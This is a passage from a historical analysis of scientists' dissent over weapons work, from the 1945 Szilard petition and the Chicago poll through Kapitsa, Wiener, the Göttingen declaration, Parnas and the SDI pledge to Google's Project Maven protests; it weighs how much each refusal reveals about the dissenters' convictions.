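| 87 or 88 | All the Oak Ridge petitions together |
| 155 | Chicago and Oak Ridge together, without the counter-petition |

The best figure for the Chicago petition is 70 signers. The signatures were spread over nine copies, each with between two and 14 names, and the Army's composite list names 70 people. Szilard reported 67 at least four times in 1945, and a receipt of 19 July among his papers also describes a petition from "67 scientists". He may have miscounted, or some sheets may have come in late. Atomic Archive gives 68 in its heading to the petition. The museum's introduction to *Szilard Petition* (Szilard, 1945) mentions seventy other signers, which would make 71, but its own list has 70 names, including Szilard's.

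Wyden's figure of 88 for Oak Ridge is probably a count of everything in the file. Gest found 67 names on the petition he had signed and 18 on the one that amended Szilard's draft. Parker and Ballantine bring the count to 87, the total Kirstein gives for all the Oak Ridge petitions. If Wyden's number comes from this count, it includes two men who had denounced Szilard. The reference publisher EBSCO credits the petition to "a dozen scientists" in New Mexico and Illinois. The dozen may come from a single sheet of 12 names that Gest found in the archives, but no one signed in New Mexico.

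### From Chicago to a secret file

Colleagues pressed a reluctant Szilard to use official channels. On 19 July he gave Compton six unsigned copies of the petition and a signed one in a sealed envelope. He asked that the envelope be opened only by someone authorised to open the president's mail, because he wanted to keep the signers' names from the Army.

Compton sent the papers to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy at Oak Ridge, on 24 July. According to Kirstein, he almost certainly included the 3 July draft without asking Szilard. Compton told Nichols that Szilard had failed to get signatures for a petition against any use of the bomb in the war, which was misleading, since 59 people had signed the harsher draft. Nichols forwarded everything to Groves the next day. He recommended sending the papers to Truman "with the proper comments", because this would help confine the scientists'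 political activity to official channels. He also claimed, based partly on a poll in Chicago, that the papers taken together supported the existing plans.

Groves kept the papers for about a week, and they reached Stimson's office on 1 August. Gest writes that Stimson had returned from Europe on 30 July, and Kirstein agrees that he was back, so only Truman was still away, until 7 August. The museum says Stimson was still in Europe, and Gest repeats this in another passage.

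In a memorandum of May 1946, Captain Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, explained why the papers had not been sent to the White House. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had been free to express their views through the Scientific Panel, so sending the papers would serve "no useful purpose", particularly while the president was abroad. He described the petition as opposing any use of the bomb in the war, and left out its condition. George Harrison put the papers in a secret file. When Gest examined the envelope in the archives, he found it roughly torn open, with no official mark of receipt.

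After Hiroshima, Szilard told the project's officers that he meant to declassify the petition and publish it. Groves had it reclassified as secret. An officer wrote to Szilard that he could only guess at the reason, but it was probably that readers might think dissension had slowed the work. Szilard later made fun of his own compliance in a short story, *My Trial as a War Criminal*. In the story he offers the petition as his defence, and the prosecutor has it struck out because Szilard had let the Army deliver it.

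A stamp on Szilard's own copy shows that the Atomic Energy Commission cancelled its classification on 23 July 1957, so the petition was officially free to publish from then. Gest gives September 1958 as the date of declassification, but this is probably the date of a Defense Department directive that did not release any particular document. The stamp on the Army's copy of the covering letter refers to that directive, dated 27 September 1958, and gives 3 November 1961 as the date of release.

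### What signing cost

Signers could foresee official displeasure, a reprimand like Wigner's and the anger of colleagues who shared Parker's views. Some would have expected to be accused of not caring about American soldiers, a charge Groves (1963) was still making against the bomb's opponents in an interview 18 years later. Szilard had told people that they risked very little, but his precautions with the envelope suggest he thought the names needed protection.

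Szilard may not have known how much danger he was in. On 4 July, the date of his covering letter, Groves wrote to Frederick Lindemann, Lord Cherwell, who was Churchill's scientific adviser and had once employed Szilard at Oxford. The exchange is in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Groves and Lindemann, 1945). Groves asked Lindemann what he and Szilard had discussed in Washington in May 1943, and Dannen points out that any disclosure of secrets could have supported a charge under the Espionage Act. The letter's date shows that Groves began looking for evidence a month before the bombings, not after them as the museum says. The petition may not have prompted the search, since Groves complained only of Szilard's attitude to security and had long disliked him.

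Cherwell's reply did not help Groves. Cherwell remembered Szilard's security as "good to the point of brusqueness", because Szilard had refused to discuss even a point arising from their work at Oxford. Szilard had mostly talked about how to prevent an arms race. Cherwell added that before the war Szilard had proposed that scientists agree not to take part in any lethal use of chain reactions.

This is some of the best evidence of Szilard's sincerity, because it comes from a man who admitted that he had not taken Szilard's worries very seriously, and who was answering a general looking for something to use against Szilard. It also makes it less likely that the petition was just part of Szilard's feud with the Army, since it shows that his concern about the weapon was older than the project. He was still feuding with the Army at the time, and on 25 July, while the petition was on its way to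 Washington, he was complaining to Groves about the project's patent rules (Szilard 1945).

Szilard suffered little harm afterwards. After the Japanese surrender, Nichols wrote to remind him that the Espionage Act still applied. Szilard moved from physics to biology in 1946, but he had been tempted to do so in 1933, so the Army may not have been the reason. He received the Atoms for Peace Award in 1959.

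Less is certain about the junior signers. The Army drew up a list of them in late 1945 and a more detailed one about a year later. It classed each signer as "Important" or "Not Important" and often noted when the person had left the project. Dannen concludes that officials used the lists for retaliation. The museum goes further and writes that few signers could continue in weapons work, because many could not get a security clearance and others still objected to the work, but it names no examples. Kirstein found continued surveillance but "no evidence of a post-petition purge".

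The lists prove that the Army was interested in the signers, and a covering note shows that officials were still consulting the file in July 1947. But the lists do not prove that anyone lost a job, because the laboratory was shrinking after the war and a clerk would have recorded departure dates in any case. If some signers did lose their clearances, that reveals little about their convictions in July 1945 unless they expected to when they signed. A signer's later refusal, on principle, to do weapons work would be better evidence of conviction.

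### Whether seventy names are better than one

The petition's 70 signatures are much better evidence than a single signature would be that others shared Szilard's objection, because even if half the signers were indifferent, that would still leave 35 who were not.

The signatures add up less well as evidence that the bomb was dangerous, because the signers may not have reached their judgements independently. In the earlier example, a single departure was evidence of danger with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. If each signature counted for as much and 70 people had judged independently, the combined ratio would be 1.3^70, or about 95 million. But the sheets went round the laboratory's divisions, and people could see which colleagues had already signed. If each of the nine sheets represented one independent judgement, the ratio would be about 11. If everyone had simply trusted Szilard, it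 would still be 1.3.

Influence is less of a problem for the evidence that the signers were sincere. Someone whom Wigner persuaded over lunch would have believed in the petition as sincerely as Wigner did, but someone who signed because the head of the division had signed and was standing there might not have believed in it at all. The director of biology and at least 11 others in biology and health signed, but the published list is alphabetical, so it doesn't show who signed first.

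Signing also became safer as more people signed, since the Army could more easily punish one physicist than 70. The Army's lists include only the people who signed, so they don't show how many others read the petition and declined to sign.

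## The scientists who stayed silent and those who never joined

Most of the project's scientists neither left nor signed anything, but there is some direct evidence of what those at the Met Lab thought. In July 1945, while Szilard was still collecting signatures, Arthur Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the chemist who then directed the laboratory, to poll the staff by secret ballot on how the bomb should be used.

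### The ballot

In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) told Compton that he had personally taken extracts from Compton's letter to eight section chiefs. He asked the chiefs to show the questions individually to some people in their groups, and he had every copy returned and destroyed. Voters chose which of five procedures came closest to their preference for using "any new weapons that may develop" against Japan. Each voter put the number of one option in an envelope, and Daniels counted the ballots. Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists* reprints the question.

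| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the militarily most effective way to bring prompt surrender at minimum human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
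| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the weapons publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapons as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels left out the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division, and estimated that about two thirds of the remaining academic staff voted. That implies a staff of about 225. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history blog, says that 150 of about 250 scientists answered. The other 100 did not necessarily decline, because Daniels had asked the chiefs to approach only some of their people, and many of those who did not vote may never have seen the question. The chiefs may also have favoured colleagues whose views they knew.

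The online transcript of Daniels's memo dates the vote to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books places the poll before the Trinity test on Monday 16 July, so the right date is probably Thursday 12 July. In that case the vote fell between Szilard's two drafts, and the voters did not yet know whether the bomb would work. Louis Morton, in his 1957 history for the U.S. Army, puts the poll at about the time of the Franck Report and writes that Stimson referred the results to the Scientific Panel. The panel reported on 16 June, so it cannot have seen results from a July vote.

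### What a military demonstration meant

Almost half the voters chose option 2, but the ballot did not define "military demonstration." Kirstein notes that the phrase could mean a limited attack on a military target that would kill few civilians, but people often used it as a euphemism for bombing both military and civilian targets. The Interim Committee's preferred target, a war plant surrounded by other buildings, was close to the second meaning.

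If the 69 people who chose option 2 had an attack like Hiroshima in mind, then 61% of the voters, including the 23 who chose option 1, accepted such an attack. If they were thinking of a bomb on an isolated base, 85% of the voters wanted something milder than what happened.

Compton took the first view. According to JF Ptak Science Books, when Washington asked for his own opinion on 23 July, he answered, "My vote is with the majority", and said that the bomb should be used, but no more drastically than needed to bring surrender. No option had a majority. A majority favored an immediate attack on a city only if at least 53 of the 69 people who chose option 2 meant such an attack. Nichols nevertheless cited the poll on 25 July as support for the existing plans. Compton's reading also suited his politics. Byers quotes a 1946 essay in which Compton proposed a world police force with atomic bombs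 to keep the peace.

Critics of the bombing cite the same figures, as the title of the Foreign Policy In Focus article suggests. They can point to the 72% who chose option 2 or 3 and wanted a demonstration first, while defenders can point to the 87% who chose one of the first three options and accepted military use in some circumstances. Both figures are correct because the two groups overlap, since options 2 and 3 allowed full use if Japan still refused to surrender.

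Other results depend less on the disputed phrase. Option 1 was the only one that mentioned prompt surrender and American casualties, which should have made it attractive in wartime, yet fewer than one voter in six chose it. Only 19 people ruled out military use altogether, and three of them chose secrecy, which the Franck committee had recommended if an international agreement looked unlikely.

### Doubters who did not sign

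A secret ballot shows private opinion better than a petition does, because voters don't have to please colleagues or fear being put on an Army list. Since voting is easy and safe, a vote doesn't prove that anyone felt strongly, but an indifferent person also gains nothing by pretending to have doubts. The main incentive to misreport was tactical, since voters may have guessed that Compton would use the result.

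If the voters were typical of the 225 staff, about 190 people preferred something milder than option 1, including about 87 who preferred one of the three options that did not begin with an attack on Japan. Seventy people signed the final petition, so roughly 17 to 120 others may have shared the signers' doubts without signing.

This estimate assumes that every signer belonged to the group Daniels polled and would have chosen one of the milder options, neither of which is certain. The signers included a technician and an Army sergeant, who were unlikely to count as academic staff, and each signer from outside the polled group adds one to the number of silent doubters within it. None of the five options matched the petition's main condition, that Japan should first hear the surrender terms in detail. Kirstein also reports that Szilard described considerable disagreement among the signers in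 his 19 July letter to Compton. Some wanted early use of the bomb, because a delay might look like concealment and make other nations distrustful. Others wanted to put off any demonstration until the United States had decided how to handle the bomb after the war.

On these figures, between 11% and 77% of the people who did not sign had doubts. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what the people who chose option 2 meant. Even the low figure shows that some people who did not sign disagreed with an immediate attack. The poll covers only Chicago, though, where staff had more time to discuss the question than at Los Alamos.

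### Taking silence for consent

Officials judged the mood of the project with less information than this. According to a note by Groves that Byers quotes, the Under Secretary of War asked him on 27 March 1945 whether there was any sign of "anyone flinching" from using the bomb. Groves replied that he had heard no rumours of it, and that flinching would make a complete mess of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work.

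By then Rotblat had already told the Army's head of intelligence at Los Alamos why he wanted to leave, and Szilard was preparing a memorandum for Roosevelt about the dangers of an arms race. Neither was an objection to bombing Japan, so Groves's answer may have been honest. But under his secrecy rules he would have heard few rumours even if people had doubts.

Even people who were free to speak sometimes kept their doubts to themselves at first. The Interim Committee's recommendation of 1 June was unanimous, but on 27 June one of its members, Ralph Bard, wrote a memorandum in favour of warning Japan about the bomb. Kirstein points out that Bard proposed a delay of only two or three days, so his dissent was modest. Without the memorandum, though, historians would probably count him as a supporter of an attack without warning. Kirstein also mentions that O. C. Brewster, an engineer on the project,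 wrote a letter against the bomb, which Truman may have seen. Others may have written letters that nobody kept.

### Why scientists stayed

Rotblat asked in his 1985 article why other scientists who had joined because of Germany did not leave when he did. The most common reason he heard was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and meant to act once there was peace. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these scientists, who had a social conscience, were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

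His evidence for this was limited. Once he had asked to leave, the Army forbade him to discuss his departure, so he relied on earlier conversations and on much later ones, when he was a well-known campaigner and former colleagues may have told him what they thought he would respect.

Curiosity is the easiest reason to believe, because people who wanted his respect were unlikely to invent it. Their absorption in the work probably had the same effect. John Simpson of the Met Lab told a Senate committee, in testimony quoted in the U.S. Army history, that in the early days "we spent little time thinking about the possible effects" of the bomb. Feynman similarly recalled forgetting why he had joined.

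Parker and Ballantine were already making the argument about American lives in 1945, when their Oak Ridge counter-petition appealed to the families of men fighting in the Pacific. Harold Agnew, who worked at Los Alamos and later headed it, recalled in the San Diego Reader's *Scientists look back on the bomb 40 years later* that many of his school friends had already died. People at the laboratory also knew that New Mexico's National Guard had surrendered in the Philippines and been forced on the Bataan Death March. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Rotblat said he thought that reports of Japanese cruelty to prisoners had changed many people's views of the bomb, and that war made people abandon their moral values.

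Fear for one's career is harder to check because few people admit to it, so Rotblat's report that some colleagues did is some evidence of it. His report also fits the difference in risk between leaving and signing. A young physicist who left would have lost his place among the people who would be hiring physicists after the war, while Szilard told potential signers that they risked only official displeasure.

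Rotblat's claim that most scientists were indifferent is his most doubtful. Most of the Chicago voters rejected the option that let the military decide how to use the bomb, though people can vote on a question without caring much about it. Many people at Los Alamos worried about what the bomb would mean for society, according to Lamperti's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (2012). Some of those who let others decide may have cared but thought themselves unqualified. Oppenheimer said in 1954 that when the Scientific Panel gave its advice, "we didn't know beans about the military situation". This may have been an excuse, but the panel had said at the time that it had no special competence in military matters.

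Some scientists may have stayed because they did not expect the government to use the bomb once Germany was out of the race. In early 1945 Goudsmit, the scientific head of the Alsos mission, remarked to an Army major that since the Germans had no bomb, the Americans would not have to use theirs. The major answered, "if we have such a weapon, we are going to use it". Lamperti takes the story from Goudsmit's memoir. If the major's answer surprised Goudsmit, some of the physicists in New Mexico probably made the same mistake and saw nothing to protest about.

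### Robert Wilson's regret

Robert Wilson, who headed the experimental physics division at Los Alamos, had more reason than most to leave. In *The Conscience of a Physicist* (1970), he recalled that he was a graduate student at Berkeley when the war began in Europe, and believed pacifism was right however just the cause against Hitler might seem. Like Rotblat, he accepted the bomb project only because Germany might get the weapon first.

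Wilson took the lead in organising discussions at Los Alamos, including one called "The impact of the gadget on civilization" ("gadget" meant the bomb). Lamperti writes that Oppenheimer came to most of these meetings and argued that the work should go on even after Germany's defeat, mainly because the world had to see the bomb in use to understand the danger and find ways to counter it. Wilson let himself be persuaded. He often argued with Oppenheimer that they should demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area, and the news of Hiroshima depressed him deeply.

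Anyone who accepted Oppenheimer's argument could think the bomb extremely dangerous and stay for that reason. Teller reasoned the same way when he refused to help with the petition. Staying is weak evidence of confidence in a project at any organisation that few worried people leave, and at Los Alamos some people may even have stayed because they were worried.

"I'd like to have stopped", Wilson later said of the weeks after Germany's surrender. "I can't understand why I didn't." He added that stopping "was not in the air". In 1970 he wrote that he had never thought of reconsidering his involvement and that, as far as he knew, none of his friends had raised the idea. He had expected at least one of the hundreds of scientists there to leave, and he regretted not leaving himself.

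Wilson's account that he never thought of leaving is not quite consistent with the meetings, where the question of continuing after Germany's defeat had evidently come up. Perhaps Oppenheimer had settled it so thoroughly in Wilson's mind that by May 1945 it no longer seemed open. Wilson's regret is also better evidence of his views in 1970 than in 1945. But his account is credible because someone who wanted to improve his reputation would more naturally claim to have agonised over leaving. None of Rotblat's reasons quite covers Wilson's case, since he argued against dropping the bomb on a city without considering leaving in response.

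One scientist, Rotblat, had left. He had worked in Wilson's cyclotron group, according to Brown in CERN Courier. Wilson must have noticed Rotblat's departure, but he did not know the real reason, and he seems not to have known it even 25 years later. If he had known, he might still have stayed, but he could at least have considered leaving.

### Turning the work down

Refusing to join is easier than leaving. A physicist who declines an invitation usually keeps his job and his colleagues, and he doesn't have to explain himself to a security officer. In the earlier model, c is small, so someone with no objection to the bomb may easily refuse because he has a family, dislikes the desert or has more interesting work. A refusal is also less likely than a departure to leave a record, since a recruiter could ask somebody else.

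Isidor Rabi had mixed reasons for turning down Oppenheimer's offer to be associate director at Los Alamos. He was already associate director of the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which developed radar. Lamperti quotes him as saying that he was serious about the war, and that "We could lose it with insufficient radar". His wife did not want to move, and they thought Los Alamos would be bad for their children. He had also opposed bombing since seeing photographs of the Japanese attack on a suburb of Shanghai, because a bomb "falls on the just and the unjust".

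The last reason sounds like a moral refusal, but Rabi did not act on it consistently. He consulted for Los Alamos, and acknowledged that his radar work helped to bomb German cities, which he "didn't mind so much" because the people were Nazis. He also accepted the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki because it helped to end the war quickly. His judgement about radar would probably have been enough to keep him in Massachusetts. Others there shared it, including Robert Bacher, who reported that many thought it crazy to move people from radar to "this fool's project", though he later made the move too.

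Other refusals seem to have been matters of principle. Lise Meitner, the Austrian physicist who had helped to explain fission, is remembered for saying that she would have nothing to do with a bomb. Franco Rasetti, who had worked with Fermi in Rome, turned down an offer to join the British and Canadian nuclear team in Montreal and later gave moral reasons. Max Born disapproved of such work, and he may never have received a formal offer because his colleagues knew his views. All three kept their posts, Meitner in Stockholm, Rasetti in Quebec and Born in Edinburgh. Meitner's refusal is perhaps the most telling because she gave up more than the others. She was unhappy in Stockholm and would have rejoined some of the best physicists in the world.

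Lamperti writes that he does not see how anyone could have justified refusing to build the bomb in 1940 or 1941, and he knows of no well-informed Western physicist who thought otherwise at the time. Rotblat's old professor Wertenstein had ruled out such work for himself in 1939, but his refusal is known only because Rotblat mentioned it, and other refusals probably went unrecorded.

Refusals also affect how to interpret the silence of those who joined. Suppose that recruiters approach 100 physicists, 20 of whom object to building a bomb. If ten of the objectors and eight of the others refuse, the share of objectors falls from 20% to 12% among the 82 who join. Army security kept other people out for different reasons. Lamperti describes how Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, of Army counter-intelligence, had four of Oppenheimer's left-wing students excluded from the project, although Oppenheimer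 and Lawrence wanted at least some of them. Nobody knows whether any of the four would have protested. Wilson's pacifism, however, did not keep him out of the project.

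## Later refusals and petitions over weapons

The three protests of 1944 and 1945 took place secretly, in wartime, under a government that tolerated some dissent. Scientists who later refused weapons work often did so publicly and in peacetime, and at least one quarrelled with his superiors under Stalin.

### Kapitsa's withdrawal from the Soviet bomb project

The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa had worked in Cambridge for 13 years when the Soviet government stopped him from returning there after a visit home in 1934. In August 1945 he joined the committee that ran the Soviet bomb project under Lavrenti Beria, the former head of the secret police. He left the committee that December, and in August 1946 Stalin dismissed him from his own institute. Some people in the West concluded that he had refused on principle to build the bomb.

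In his letters to Stalin, published in Moscow in 1989, he gave other reasons. On 3 October 1945 he complained that Beria did not respect scientists, and asked to leave. On 25 November he asked again, writing that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score. He wanted a single plan and a single leader, a cheaper and quicker route than copying the Americans, and a rule requiring a scientist's signature on administrators' orders.

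Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, suggests that Kapitsa's requests to resign were a bid for more power. Kapitsa complained that he felt responsible for the whole project but had "no power to do things my way". He also wanted leaders chosen for what they had already accomplished, echoing a common criticism of Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head. In 1943, his letters of complaint to Stalin and other leaders had won him his own government department for producing oxygen. If Kozhevnikov is right, Kapitsa was threatening to resign to get his way, but Stalin accepted the resignation.

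David Holloway also concludes, in The New York Review of Books, that Kapitsa did not oppose a Soviet bomb. According to Holloway, Stalin showed the November letter to Beria, who spread the rumour that Kapitsa was unpatriotic and did not want to work on the weapon. The story that later made Kapitsa a hero in the West therefore seems to have begun with this rumour.

But Kapitsa was unlikely to raise a moral objection in a letter to Stalin, since he was good at finding arguments that his reader would accept. When the police arrested the physicist Lev Landau in 1938, Kapitsa wrote to Stalin the same day, arguing that the loss would harm Soviet science and conceding that Landau should answer for any crime. He might have hated the bomb and still complained only about how the project was managed. Still, he went into more detail about speeding up the work than a pretext required. After his dismissal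 he worked on energy beams for defence against aircraft and missiles, though by then he was also trying to regain favour.

Beria wanted to arrest Kapitsa, and Holloway reports that Stalin refused, saying "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him." A commission then condemned Kapitsa's oxygen machines, and a rival took over his department. He did research at his country house for several years, while the bomb project succeeded without him, and became director of his institute again only in 1955. He could hardly have foreseen all of this in 1945, but he knew that it was dangerous to criticise Beria. The risk he took is strong evidence that he cared about the authority of scientists but almost no evidence that he thought the bomb was dangerous, because nothing in his letters connects the two.

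### Wiener's refusal to share a paper

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked during the Second World War on a device to predict the paths of enemy aircraft for anti-aircraft gunners. Galison (1994), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, treats this work as the origin of cybernetics, Wiener's science of control and communication. After the war, a Boeing engineer working on guided missiles asked Wiener for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* published his reply in January 1947.

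In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) wrote that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing scientific information was "not a necessarily innocent act". He argued that the atomic scientists had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it. He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect Americans. This was too sweeping, since missiles can also shoot down aircraft, a problem he had worked on himself.

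Wiener's refusal did not stop Boeing from getting the paper, which belonged to a government organisation, and he told the engineer that he could ask for it there. He admitted that he could "only protest pro forma", and was glad that the paper was hard to find because this let him raise the moral question. He did not work for Boeing and had little to lose by refusing, so somebody who merely wanted to look principled could have written the same letter.

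Wiener also wrote that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". Strand writes in *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut* that Wiener cancelled a talk at a symposium on calculating machines because the military had paid for it. Triclot writes in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* that he left computer science, which depended mostly on military money, and worked on artificial limbs and other aids for disabled people. Giving up a field he had helped to create is much better evidence of his beliefs than the letter. But Wiener also disliked large, secretive laboratories run by administrators, and this alone might have driven him away from military research.

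Triclot reports that Wiener first thought he could destroy his work or keep it to himself, but later decided that others would soon reach the same results and might care less about the consequences. He therefore publicised the dangers of computers and warned trade unionists in particular about automated factories.

Wiener's letter impressed scientists at General Electric's laboratory in Schenectady, Strand writes, and Kurt Vonnegut, who worked for the company, wrote a story about a professor who refuses to be a weapon. The idea of scientists censoring themselves disturbed others. There is no sign that the letter slowed any missile programme.

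### The Göttingen declaration

In April 1957 eighteen West German nuclear scientists publicly refused to work on nuclear weapons. They included Werner Heisenberg, Max Born, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission with Fritz Strassmann. Konrad Adenauer's government wanted to equip the new West German army with tactical nuclear weapons, which he described as merely a development of artillery.

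The scientists had first objected in private. Horst Kant's *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (2002) describes a letter of 19 November 1956 from 14 physicists to the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss. They met him in January and agreed not to publish their concerns for the time being. On 5 April Adenauer made his remarks about artillery to the press, and Weizsäcker drafted a statement. Hahn gathered most of the signatures within days and released the text on Friday 12 April, so it appeared in Saturday's newspapers. Kant thinks Hahn wanted people to read it over the weekend, before the government could reply.

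According to the text in the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*, a tactical bomb has an effect similar to the Hiroshima bomb's, and hydrogen bombs could probably wipe out the whole West German population. The signers accepted that fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace, but did not believe it would do so reliably in the long run. They thought a small country like theirs should give up nuclear weapons voluntarily. None of them would take part in making, testing or using such weapons, though they wanted to continue working on peaceful nuclear energy.

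Strassmann wrote to Hahn on 10 April that he could sign the refusal without hesitation but disliked the sentence about defending Western freedom against communism. He thought it committed nobody to anything and suggested cutting the political passages. The sentence stayed in and he signed anyway, so the declaration doesn't show his reservations.

The signers seem to have given up little at first by refusing. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, and Adenauer was seeking American ones, so nobody was asking the physicists to build a bomb. But their refusal made it embarrassing for them to accept such work later, which Fearon called tying hands. The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957) read the declaration as a hint that they would not cooperate with any German bomb project. That hint mattered because West Germany had few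 other nuclear physicists of their standing.

They also risked their influence in Bonn. Most of those who had written to Strauss belonged to the government's Atomic Commission, and he was indignant when they went public. But Hahn, Heisenberg and Weizsäcker had all worked on the German wartime uranium project, and a public refusal could only improve their reputations abroad. Their interest in peaceful nuclear energy gave them another reason to separate it from weapons. Neither motive applies well to Born, who had left Germany in 1933 and disapproved of bomb work during the war.

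Fear of seeming pro-communist also affected which statements people signed. Hahn refused to sign the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in 1955 because he thought it leaned left. That July he issued his own Mainau Declaration, which 16 Nobel laureates signed at first and dozens more later. It received less attention than the manifesto, which Kant attributes partly to Russell's better preparation of the press. Hahn's refusal to sign Russell's text is therefore almost no evidence of how dangerous he thought the bomb was.

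Adenauer invited five of the Göttingen signers to a meeting, where, according to Kant, they more or less held their ground. But as Kuoppamäki points out in *50 Years of Anti-Nuke* (2007), they did not keep nuclear weapons out of Germany. In March 1958 the West German parliament voted to give the army the means to deliver them, with the warheads under American control. West Germany never built its own bomb, but it had already promised not to in 1954, so little of the credit belongs to the declaration. The declaration probably had more effect on public opinion, and a mass campaign against nuclear arms followed in 1958.

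### Parnas and the missile-defence panel

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, would have tracked and destroyed missiles in flight, partly from space. In May 1985 the organisation running it invited David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, to join a panel on the computing the system would need. Members were paid $1,000 a day. Parnas resigned on 28 June.

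Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, published the eight short essays that he had sent with his resignation. He argued that nobody could trust the software, for these reasons among others:

- Its writers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day.
- Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before a war.
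- The battle would be too short for programmers to find and correct errors, which is how military software usually becomes reliable.
- The system would have to combine many large programs that different people could change independently.

He wrote that these conclusions had nothing to do with politics. He had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years and had never objected to defence research. His resignation is unusually informative because a general dislike of weapons would not explain it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, he also told reporters he was willing to stake his professional reputation on the programme's failure. Other software engineers could check his reasoning, so a careless argument would have hurt him more than losing the fee.

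In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, an interview two years later, Parnas (1987) said that he had expected to lose all his military contracts at once and was surprised that he did not. The loss he expected matters more than the actual loss for judging what he believed in 1985. His views had also changed by 1987, when he said that he wanted no more contracts with the American military and would not work on nuclear weapons for any country, though he would not rule out other weapons. Readers who know only his later views could easily mistake his resignation, which was on technical grounds, for a pacifist one.

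He also described how his colleagues justified staying. Some knew that the system Reagan had described was not real but told him it was good for their laboratories. If he reported them fairly, many scientists who continued to take the money agreed with him about the software.

Officials could do without Parnas and find experts who disagreed with him. *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986), by the Eastport Study Group, a panel from industry, government and universities, concluded that the necessary software was achievable. Parnas had already told a Congressional committee that the country could never trust it, as Gordon reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (1985). The government never built the system, so nobody has tested his prediction directly. High costs, technical problems with the weapons themselves and the end of the Cold War are plausible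 reasons why the government abandoned it, and it is hard to say how much his resignation contributed.

### The pledge to refuse missile-defence money

While Parnas was giving up a paid position, physicists at the University of Illinois and Cornell were asking colleagues to pledge not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative. By the spring of 1986 about 6,500 scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the faculty of the 20 leading American physics departments. Many signers thought the proposed missile shield was unworkable and likely to speed up the arms race. Some also worried that military money would distort university research.

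The programme needed research on lasers, sensors and computing, so a laser physicist who signed was turning down grants he might well have won, while someone who studied distant galaxies usually gave up nothing by signing.

Suppose laser physics and astronomy each have 100 physicists, half of whom oppose the programme. Among the laser physicists, 30 opponents and two others sign. Among the astronomers, who have no grants to lose, 40 opponents and 20 others sign, some of them to please colleagues. A laser physicist's signature is therefore stronger evidence of opposition, with a likelihood ratio of 15 compared with 2 for an astronomer's. The astronomers produce nearly twice as many signatures, so a newspaper that reported only the total would give most weight to the weaker evidence.

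The pledge helped critics show Congress that many physicists doubted the programme, but it did not stop university research, because enough other scientists applied for the money in the signers' place.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Google supplied some of the technology, and its contract became public in March 2018. Employees wrote a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and promise that the company would never build warfare technology. About 4,000 people signed the letter, and roughly a dozen resigned.

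The signers were about 5 per cent of the workforce. Signing carried some risk because their employer could see their names, but the company had a tradition of open argument and could not easily have dismissed thousands of engineers. Those who resigned gave up more, but good software engineers could find well-paid work quickly, so the risk to their careers was much smaller than the one Rotblat's colleagues had feared. The signers were nevertheless objecting to work that the company had taken on and that some of them could have been asked to do.

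On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not design AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google would continue to work with the military in other areas, so the signers did not get the ban on all warfare technology that they had requested.

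There is good evidence that this protest changed policy. The decision came within three months of the news, and Greene reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Bad publicity may have mattered too, but the staff had created much of it. Google's managers also had to worry about recruiting AI researchers, who were scarce. None of the earlier protests can be linked so directly to a decision.

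The protest had a limited effect. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and another executive wrote that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together to support national security. Managers had made the pledge voluntarily, and employees had no contract that let them enforce it.

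### Staff protests of 2025 and 2026

Protesting had become riskier by the time the pledge disappeared. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. That May, about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. In 2025 some of DeepMind's London staff tried to form a union, which managers cannot wait out as easily as a petition.

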